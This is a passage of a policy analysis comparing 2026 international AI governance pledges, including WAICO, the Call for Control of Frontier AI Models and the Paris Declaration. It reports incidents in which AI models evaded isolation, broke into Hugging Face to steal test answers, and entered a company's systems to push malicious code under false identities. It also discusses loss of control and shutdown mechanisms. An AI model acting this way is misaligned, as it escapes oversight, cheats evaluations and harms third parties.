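Critics see WAICO as a way for China to set the rules for AI. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) says the launch shows Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, says that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat". CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a survey of experts by a Central European institute, describes the first 29 signatories as countries of the Global South. That description leaves out the close relations that Russia, Belarus and Serbia all have with Beijing.

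China is most likely to gain influence through standards, because they sound technical and attract little attention. If WAICO's members adopted a standard for medical AI that Chinese products already met, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage in dozens of countries, and a hospital that had built its systems around the standard would find it costly to change. China also proposed the organisation, houses it, and will probably pay for much of it.

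WAICO is also in some tension with China's own principles. At Chapel Hill, China's vice-minister asked for the UN to lead on standards, but two months earlier his government had founded WAICO to do that outside the UN system. China's answer, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes in its summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, though a secretary-general has good reasons to be polite to a large member state, and it does not give the UN any control over the organisation.

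Defenders reply that the United States does the same thing more openly. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's view that the world can follow either an open, multilateral path led by China or an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. This comparison is too favourable to China, which has also restricted exports, including rare earths, but it is accurate about exclusion. A small country can join WAICO by signing, whereas Pax Silica is open only to partners that the United States trusts.

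Governments that join WAICO do not seem to think they have chosen a side. Indonesia and Kazakhstan helped found it in July and endorsed the American-led Kyoto Vision in October. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. These governments presumably want training, investment and compute from whoever offers them. The best protection against Chinese dominance may be members' ability to compare China's offers with American and European ones, provided that WAICO's standards don't make switching expensive.

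### Too little on frontier risk

The other main criticism, that these texts contain almost nothing about the most capable models, is largely correct. The word "safe" appears in nearly all of them, usually next to "trustworthy" or "equitable", but only the American-led resolution and China's action plan describe what governments might do to make AI safe. Neither addresses loss of control as directly as the Seoul ministers did.

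Most of the signatories, including Togo and Dominica, have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have little reason to devote a short text to the subject. This explanation does not apply to China, which hosts the organisation and whose companies are only some months behind the American leaders.

Governments can deal with different AI problems in different forums. China and Brazil both accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, the UN panel has a mandate to assess risks, and China has been discussing AI dangers directly with the United States. A development organisation such as WAICO need not repeat all of this. But a model can move from one setting to another. WAICO could help dozens of countries adopt Chinese open-weight models that no outsider had tested for dangerous abilities, and those countries would learn nothing from China's talks with the United States.

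WAICO's Council could fix much of this without amending the treaty. It can create a working group, which could ask Chinese developers to share evaluation results with every member before WAICO recommends a model. Members without their own testing institutes would gain the most, and the rule would burden China less than any limit on development. It would also test how seriously Beijing takes the word "safe" in the agreement.

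## What do the safety pledges of autumn 2026 ask for?

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers without their developers intending it. That autumn, governments returned to the dangers that the New Delhi declaration had left out. In September, leaders from 20 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and the United States and China agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, in which the companies promised to build ways to shut down their models.

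### What brought safety back

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the group held a meeting on AI at its June summit in Evian. The Paris signatories later listed this meeting among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". The G7 had taken up the subject before the summer's accidents, but the accidents made it urgent.

France's foreign minister described two sets of accidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Barrot, 2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around protections meant to cut them off from the internet. They then broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise they had to solve. In the other set, several versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which also should have had no internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code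 under false identities. Barrot pointed out that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure, and thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

At Seoul in 2024, ministers had described a model getting around its safeguards as a possibility. Governments now had real examples of models causing trouble without a criminal or terrorist directing them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an OpenAI test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

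In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, also publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On 21 September the UN's new scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, which he heads.

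### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their joint appeal on the same day as the panel's warning, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signatories came from these countries:

- in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
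- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Kazakhstan and Singapore
- in the Middle East: Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- in Africa: Kenya and South Africa
- in North America: Canada

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries signed the Call, though Aguirre counts 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The Call stayed open for others to join, and about 30 countries had done so by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

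The United States and China, home to the leading developers, did not sign at the launch, and neither did Britain, Japan or India. Although France was about to bring the subject before the Security Council, it did not sign either, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out.

#### The three requests

The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They "call for" action but do not promise any. They made one request to companies, one to governments and one to the members of the UN.

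The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Access matters because an evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product may miss what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. But a request to companies doesn't make testing mandatory. A government would have to require it, and none of the leaders promised to pass such a law.

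The Call asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. The leaders also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and they hoped to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. These aims probably made the Call easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign. They also address a weakness of earlier safety pledges, which assumed that a country had its own testing institute or could rely on someone else's.

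The last and most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Governments would have to agree on the thresholds, someone would have to test models against them, and developers would have to give the testers access. The leaders did not settle any of this or say what states should do once they had convened.

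NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, gave a stronger version of this request. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), a summary credited to NTB describes an institution that could summon states that cross the limits. Under the Call, states would meet to discuss any model that crosses the thresholds. An institution that could summon states would be closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board can refer a country to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear safeguards agreement.

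#### The Norwegian critics

Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told Eriksen that the Call involved no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions. He described it as a promise to want to make rules, rather than actual rules. His description is accurate, though it slightly overstates the commitment, since the leaders promised only to explore an institution that might make some rules.

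Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, objected that Støre cannot control what an American company develops by signing a pledge. He also thought it typical of Europe to regulate when it could be innovating, but said such appeals might do some good in the long run. His first point is right about Norway but less so about the signatories as a group, because the EU can fine companies that offer models in its market that violate its AI Act, and American developers want European customers. Støre accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

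### The Security Council meeting

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. The Council had first met on AI in July 2023, when it heard from Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic. This time, Altman and Amodei took part to answer questions about accidents involving their own companies' models, one of which had broken into Hugging Face.

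The executives warned that increasingly powerful systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Aguirre reports that the three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents.

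A company has good commercial reasons to ask for common standards. A company that spends a month testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that releases one untested, and a shared rule removes that disadvantage. A shared rule may also suit large companies because small competitors find it harder to pay for compliance. Neither motive makes the request wrong, and Delangue's company had just learned how another developer's poorly contained test could harm it.

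Of the bodies involved in these texts, only the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. The United States and China can each veto them. A day earlier, in the General Assembly, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so a binding resolution on model testing had very little chance of passing.

Barrot calls the meeting the first step in an effort that will take time but is "irreversible". That seems too confident, because many people in 2023 also saw the Bletchley summit as a first step, and 15 months later leaders met in Paris and hardly mentioned AI safety.

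### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The French presidency (Élysée) published the text they discussed as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government (Government.nl) published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

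The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society supporters, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but omits the civil society supporters and one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The remaining nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

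In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French and Dutch versions add "verification" to that list. The addition is welcome, but the signatories did not say who would verify what.

The declaration has three commitments. The table separates the promises that everyone made from those of policy makers and developers, and quotes the verbs.

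| Commitment | Who promises | Wording | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | All signatories | "are committed to establishing" a common framework | No date |
| Evaluation | All signatories | "agree to publish" findings in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Responsibility | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
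| Responsibility | Policy makers | "recognize the need" for clear liability laws | An opinion, with no promise to legislate |
| Responsibility | Developers | "commit to disclose" abilities, limitations and known risks | Does not specify when or to whom |
| Responsibility | Developers | commit to "support" independent evaluation | "Where appropriate" and in line with existing practices |
| Responsibility | Developers | "commit to implement" shutdown mechanisms | Only for operations "within their control" |
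| Responsibility | Developers | "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards | No action |
| Responsibility | Developers | "are committed to working on" a clear governance structure | Working on it is enough |
| Early warning | All signatories | "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting | No promise to report |
| Early warning | Policy makers | "commit to offer" confidential channels to whistleblowers | No date |

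#### Evaluation

The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that become more autonomous or pursue aims their developers did not intend, "including loss of control". The G20 ministers had named none of these dangers ten weeks earlier.

The promise to publish findings in a standard format may be the most useful in this part. When two laboratories test the same ability with different questions, tools and numbers of attempts, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. The signatories also plan a public repository, which "could" contain test protocols and results. They recognise a role for the international network of safety institutes in making methods and results comparable.

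Each signatory would presumably decide which of its own findings are sensitive. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen should stay private, but withholding such findings makes the public least likely to see the most important results. Government evaluators could read these results confidentially if the common framework gave them the right.

#### Responsibility

The strongest phrase in the declaration is "We commit to ensure strict compliance". This commitment covers a model's whole life cycle, with oversight by authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. Its value depends on where a company operates. The EU's AI Act already sets requirements in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised any standards, a company can comply without doing anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in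 the United States, whose government did not sign.

Policy makers have only one soft duty of their own in this part. They recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, partly to protect victims and partly to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

Developers promised more, above all "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations". These mechanisms include restrictions and pauses as well as complete shutdowns, and they cover "training and internal use". This improves on a promise that begins at release, because models can cause harm earlier, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In principle, a regulator or researcher could also check the promise by asking a company to demonstrate the mechanism.

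However, developers promised to build a way to shut down their models without promising to use it. The signatories named no model capability, accident or test result that would oblige a company to stop, whereas the companies at Seoul had promised to hold back any model that exceeded their own risk thresholds. The pledge also covers only models "within their control". That limit is fair because no company can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded, but it also excludes a model that has copied itself to someone else's server, which is the case where people would most want to shut it down.

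The declaration is lenient on open-weight models, which several signatories publish or host. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They want to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety, but do not suggest how.

Their promise on internal governance also combines strong and weak wording. They "recognize the importance" that governance "must mandate" real-time monitoring of new abilities, rigorous internal testing and reporting lines that protect researchers. A company that recognised the importance of these measures without adopting any of them would be acting badly, but it would not have broken this promise.

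#### Early warning

All signatories are "committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning. They consider rapid alert systems essential because one failure can set off others. They also want a shared classification of incidents and timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control, and signs that serious harm is coming. This information might pass among companies, among governments, or between the two.

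The sentence meant to put this into practice is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI could therefore decline to report its next accident without breaking the declaration, although other laws might require it to.

The firmest duty on policy makers is to offer secure, confidential channels to employees and others who want to report systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". It is clear who must act and what they must do, and they are able to do it. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. But a government in Oslo or Ottawa can receive a warning from an engineer in San Francisco far more easily than it can save that engineer's job, so the pledge offers less protection to the people most likely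 to need it.

#### Development in a safety text

The declaration begins with development, as the signatories say they want AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" and call its responsible development and adoption "unprecedented drivers" of progress. They aim "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". In two nearby sentences they combine protecting society with encouraging innovation and wider use, and they mention wider adoption again when they explain why models need independent evaluation.

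This repeats the OECD's 2019 argument about trust. The argument gives companies a reason to sign, and most signatories surely believe it. But like the OECD's ministers, they did not say which aim should come first when safety requires slower adoption.

#### American companies without their government

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did not need the US government's permission to promise shutdown mechanisms or disclosure, and they can keep both promises on their own.

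They cannot provide the public oversight that the declaration also relies on. An American company may decide that outside evaluation of a model is not "appropriate", and none of the nine governments is its home regulator. Google's absence also matters, because its models are among the most capable and the declaration does not cover it.

Macron had tried this before, in 2018, when he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the same forum. Microsoft and other American companies supported it, but the first Trump administration did not. The United States joined three years later, under President Joe Biden. This suggests that a government can eventually endorse a text its companies have signed, although in this case it did so only after an election changed the administration.

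Britain said in 2025 that it refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the text neglected national security. Its signature on the new declaration, which deals with security at length, fits that explanation. After the meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year and can set the agenda, but it will need the agreement of the United States, China and Russia.

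### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing each published only three sentences on the AI dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both versions.

Apart from the American use of "super intelligence", the versions differ only in small ways, such as the timing of the next exchange, which the White House gave as "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as "in November 2026". It matters more that each government issued its own account, because neither account will settle the question if they later disagree about what they promised.

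Neither version uses the word "safety", although CBS News called the arrangement an "AI safety channel". The governments also did not define "incident". Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone".

The comparison shows what is missing. When the United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment. Eight years later, in 1971, they signed a further agreement that created a duty to use the line in a defined emergency. Each had to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. For AI, an equivalent duty might cover a model that escapes its developer's control and reaches computers in the other country.

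Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered a narrower subject than the new dialogue, but it was more definite than anything in the three sentences.

On 19 November 2026, reports from the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI between the United States and China. The phrase comes from officials' remarks, so it deserves less weight than the three sentences, which are themselves only summaries. It could mean a shared list of things that no model should do, such as designing a pathogen, or a promise to warn each other. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell which models the guardrails cover or whether either government would check the other's compliance.

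At the same gathering, Trump again rejected global rules for AI. This need not contradict the talk of guardrails. He can negotiate a bilateral understanding himself and abandon it when he likes, whereas a global body might make decisions about American companies that he opposes. Bessent's part in both the China talks and the Paris meeting also suggests that the administration will discuss AI's dangers but does not want to share authority over them. This matters greatly for other countries, because an accident with an American or Chinese model could harm people in Kenya or Norway, whose governments would have no seat in the dialogue and no right to know what was said.

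### Demands for stronger rules

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris text is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, which is probably its most serious omission. Without a limit, common tests can show that one model is more dangerous than another, but not that a model is too dangerous to use. A company under pressure to release such a model will be tempted to decide that it is safe enough.

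The Future of Life Institute wants governments to act without waiting for an international agreement. In the institute's response to the UN meetings, Aguirre welcomed the calls for coordination but listed four things that every country should impose immediately:

- licences that make companies guarantee their systems are safe and controllable, before development and again before release
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when systems cause significant harm
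- a halt to the most dangerous abilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems
- exclusion from the market for companies that do not meet basic safety requirements

These demands differ in how much the autumn's signatories could do alone. The EU, Canada or Australia could refuse to admit an unlicensed model, which would put more pressure on an American company than another declaration would. But their own hospitals, businesses and cyber defenders might then lose access to the best tools. Liability is the least disruptive of the four, and the Paris policy makers have already accepted that the law needs to be clearer.

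European sales rules would not be enough to halt recursive self-improvement, because the work happens inside a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, that could continue it without selling anything in Europe. Only a company's home government could license a model before development or inspect the laboratory. Aguirre also demands that companies "guarantee" safety, but researchers cannot currently prove that a frontier model will always behave well. A government could therefore refuse every licence, which some campaigners would welcome, or it could ask for strong evidence instead of a guarantee. Asking for evidence would be easier to defend to the public and harder for companies to dismiss.

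Pause IA, a French campaign group, asks for a treaty to stop the race. It called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*). The route was well chosen, because the American and Chinese governments could do most to slow frontier development, and neither joined the Call at its launch or signed the Paris Declaration. A treaty between them would have to specify what counts as stopping and give each a way to find out whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model. The two governments' three sentences from September include neither a definition of stopping nor a way to check for secret training.

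## How do the two kinds of pledge compare, clause by clause?

In most development pledges, governments promise to act themselves and mention no danger from AI, whereas in safety pledges they name several dangers and leave much of the work to companies. These differences distinguish the two kinds of pledge better than the verbs do, because governments mix firm and weak verbs in both.

### Eight texts side by side

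The table covers eight texts, from the first AI summit to autumn 2026. The rows on the Kyoto Vision and the San Francisco Declaration are based on reports by IANS and Times of Oman, which paraphrase some of the wording.

| Text | Who must act | Strongest verb | Main object | Risks named | Regulation | Deadline, measure or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Governments and developers | "resolve to" | Understanding the risks of frontier AI | Cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | "Pro-innovation and proportionate"; each country decides | Another summit in 2024 |
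| Paris statement, 2025 | Governments | Reaffirm a commitment (to start a UN dialogue) | Wider access, sustainability, AI in the public interest | Threats to the integrity of information, market concentration | More international cooperation on governance | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Governments, and industry if it wishes | "remain committed to" | Spreading access to AI and its use | None | Policies that "enable innovation"; voluntary industry measures | None |
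| Carolina Principles, 2026 | G20 governments | "aim to" | Moving technologies from laboratory to market | None | Existing rules first, new ones for gaps | None |
| Kyoto Vision, 2026 | Science ministries | Commit to | AI for scientists, new kinds of research funding | None | Nothing | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Ten governments | Commit to | Protecting AI supply chains | Theft of technology, economic coercion, disruption, hostile control | Lighter for innovation, stricter for access to technology | Five working groups, no deadline |
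| Call for Control, 2026 | Companies, governments, UN members | "call for" | Human control of frontier AI | Models that evade safeguards and break into other systems | Mandatory testing, common standards, perhaps a new institution | None yet; the institution would enable verification |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Governments, researchers, developers | "commit to" | Evaluating frontier AI and limiting its risks | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, removal of safeguards | Compliance with national safety standards, clearer liability | Published findings and outside evaluation, no deadline |

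Only one of the eight texts contains a dated promise, which was to hold another meeting. The Paris signatories of 2026 at least agreed to publish some findings, which outsiders could use. Any check on the development texts may have to come from a national legislature. Bureaucracy Times reports that the US Senate's appropriations committee wants the State Department to produce a strategy that covers Pax Silica. The committee put this in an explanatory statement on the 2027 budget. The statement is not itself law, and a broad strategy might not identify who receives the money.

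The firmest verb, "commit", appears in both columns of the table, but it constrains signatories more in some rows than in others. A science minister who commits to investing in young researchers can choose the amount, while a developer that commits to building a way to shut down its models must build one to keep the pledge.

Summaries often make a pledge's wording firmer. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that the New Delhi text ends with a commitment to the "implementation of shared objectives", but the text itself commits its endorsers only to "advancing our shared aspirations".

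The column on regulation does not divide the texts neatly. The ten governments at San Francisco want innovation-friendly AI policy, but they also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence or control". They would regulate the companies that build AI more lightly and be stricter about who may buy from those companies or invest in them. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, notes that the declaration created no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions. It also says some EU members still feared that Washington's rules were broad enough to limit Europe's freedom to make its own, an objection governments usually raise against global safety rules.

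The opening paragraphs of these texts are little help in classifying them, because nearly every government wants to be on record as favouring progress. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with the participants' belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The leaders who signed the Call for Control also began with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies, and only then turned to "serious risks". The Bletchley declaration opened with "enormous global opportunities".

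### The Carolina Principles and the Paris Declaration

The Carolina Principles and the Paris Declaration of 2026 are the best pair to compare closely. Governments agreed to them ten weeks apart, and four G20 members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) also signed in Paris.

#### The count

In the Carolina Principles, each of the 24 numbered points under "We aim to" counts as one operative clause. In the Paris Declaration, each place where some or all signatories "commit to", "are committed to" or "agree to" something specific counts as one clause, even if several actions follow the verb. The count excludes opinions, such as what signatories "recognize", and the sentence that only announces the three main commitments.

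A clause promotes a technology if carrying out the clause would fund, build, spread or deregulate that technology. A clause restrains a technology if carrying out the clause would lead someone to find, measure, report or limit a risk. This classification depends on the action, whatever reason the signatories give for it.

| Text | Promote | Restrain | Could do either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
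| Carolina Principles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The five ambiguous points all concern regulation. The G20 ministers aim to apply existing sector rules, rely on existing law while leaving regulators some flexibility, favour standards based on performance, update rules that no longer fit, and use data from trials when writing or revising regulations. A government could do each of these in a way that tightened or loosened the rules.

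The two texts are more lopsided than they seem on a first reading, because neither requires its signatories to act on their second aim, which was innovation for the Paris signatories and trust and risk for the G20 ministers. The Paris signatories wrote warmly about innovation, but only when describing their beliefs and reasons. The G20 ministers mentioned trust and risk only in adjectives and qualifications, such as "while maintaining appropriate risk management" in the point on supervised trials.

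#### Two clauses that are hard to classify

One of the ambiguous Carolina points is to "apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks to emerging technologies, where appropriate". Whether this means more or less regulation depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company sells an unapproved AI tool for reading medical scans. The company faces a new requirement if the medicines agency starts applying its existing rules to the tool, but avoids one if the country drops a special AI law it was about to pass because existing rules will do.

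In Paris, the signatories committed to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards, under official oversight and with independent evaluation, to foster trust and "enable wider adoption of AI". The table counts this commitment as restraint because it limits what developers can do, but its aim is partly to promote AI. The restraint may well speed up adoption. A hospital that refuses to buy an untested model might buy it once an independent laboratory has examined it.

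#### How much depends on the rule

Other counting rules would change the numbers somewhat. The Carolina point on new regulation counts as promoting because it limits new rules to gaps, but it also says some will be necessary. Moving it to the ambiguous column would give 18 and 6. In the Government.nl version, the Paris signatories twice put two actions under one verb, pairing publishing findings with creating a shared repository, and disclosing risks with supporting outside evaluation. Splitting these pairs would give eleven clauses instead of nine, all still on the side of restraint.

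The count also weights every clause equally, although a working shutdown mechanism could matter more than all the points on research grants combined, and a large research budget more than a repository nobody uses.

#### The same words for different things

Both texts contain promises about testing, but for different purposes. The G20 ministers support "real-world testing environments" to judge the "feasibility or performance" of a technology. The Paris signatories mention stress tests and red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company could test its product's performance for a year without learning whether the product helps people write malicious software.

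The G20 ministers prefer standards that are "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led", while the Paris signatories promised to comply with standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". These positions can be compatible, because an authority can recognize a standard that industry has written. European product law works roughly this way.

The wording on predictability is almost identical. The ministers want the path through regulation to be "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable", and the Paris signatories want rules that are "clear, understandable, and predictable". Companies can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that keeps changing, so they had reason to welcome both statements.

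A government could therefore usually carry out both texts without contradiction. The difficulty would arise when an evaluator finds something worrying and asks for another month before a model's release. The Paris text would support waiting, while the Carolina ministers would also want the government to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". A regulator would have to decide how long a delay a given risk justifies, and neither group provided a way to do so.

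### How the texts combine development and safety

Governments that want both development and safety have to connect them somehow, and they have tended to do it in one of four ways.

#### Safety as a condition of adoption

The signatories in Paris in 2026 wanted to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". The New Delhi endorsers likewise called secure and robust AI the foundation of public trust. Linking safety to adoption gives an economics minister a reason to pay for evaluations, but it also makes the case for safety depend on attracting customers. A government that tests models mainly to encourage their use has little reason to publish a result that would discourage it.

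The Call for Control partly avoids this problem. It also aims to realise AI's potential, but the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland requires that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". That requirement would still hold if control reduced sales.

#### Safety as one goal among several

The leaders at Seoul in 2024 called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". In Paris the next year, governments wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", with safety fifth of the seven. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) moved safety to first, describing the Paris priorities as "safe, ethical, open, and inclusive" AI. It also grouped Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as a summit that emphasised frontier risks, which overstates the attention the Paris statement gave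 them.

Because the list is unranked, each government can find its own priority in it. But the list doesn't help when items conflict, such as when a developer must decide whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, which would make the model more open but perhaps less safe.

Governments can combine safety and development aims and still be specific. At the G7's Evian summit in June 2026, commitments to protect children included building safety into products from the start, adapting chatbots' language to a user's age, and acting jointly against AI-generated images of child abuse. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also lists a move from separate national regulations towards a common framework, which companies have long wanted. Specific commitments were probably easier to agree on because almost nobody would defend harm to children.

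#### Reliability in place of safety

The G20 ministers wanted the deployment of technology to be "secure, reliable, trustworthy, and widespread". A reliable system does what its user expects every time, while a safe one does not cause serious harm. Reliability makes a system safer when harm comes from errors, as when a medical model overlooks a tumour, but it does not stop somebody from deliberately using the system to do harm.

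The international network of AI safety institutes, which Britain now coordinates, made a similar substitution when it dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The new name does not necessarily mean that the network's work has changed, and the Paris signatories of 2026 still looked to it to make results comparable.

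#### Silence

The published accounts of the Kyoto and San Francisco texts mention no harm that AI itself might cause. The omission matters little for promises such as fellowships for young physicists, which hardly need a clause on losing control of AI.

This matters more at San Francisco, where one proposed working group would promote the use of AI "across key economic sectors" and another would deal with security and resilience. If companies install AI agents in ports and energy networks, an agent's mistake could cause the kind of disruption that the signatories want to prevent. The two groups ought to meet, or the security group may spend its time fixing problems caused by the AI use that the other group promoted.

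#### What is missing

None of the eight texts sets a safety limit at which developers must stop. The Call for Control comes closest: it suggests convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but does not say what should happen next. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to observe limits, though they could choose the limits themselves.

### What published text analyses have found

The best-known large, systematic comparisons of AI texts deal with ethical principles and predate the pledges of 2026. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) coded 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, in 73, followed by fairness in 68. Avoiding harm, the category that includes safety, appeared in 60.

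In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020) sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents, including the OECD and G20 principles, into eight themes. All 36 covered fairness, 81% covered safety and security, and only 69% covered human control of technology, the theme closest to the autumn's worries about loss of control.

Such studies show what people who write principles choose to mention. They are less suited to comparing pledges, because a passing reference can count as much as a detailed promise. Their categories can also hide differences between the two kinds of pledge. In *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 guidelines and found reliability, safety and trustworthiness, treated as a single category, in more than three-quarters of them. The Carolina Principles would qualify for that category several times over,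 although the word "safety" never appears in them.

Word counts can also mislead. All nine operative clauses of the Paris Declaration of 2026 concern risk, but "adoption" and "safety" each appear four times in its body. Comparing only those counts would suggest that the signatories cared equally about both.

The G7 Research Group, which counted 47 AI promises at the Kananaskis summit, uses a method closer to the clause count above. Its analysts count specific, publicly stated intentions to act and leave out expressions of belief. This requires more judgement than searching for words, and two careful readers may disagree about some clauses. If the counting rule is public, they can at least see what they disagree about.

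### Who signed on both sides

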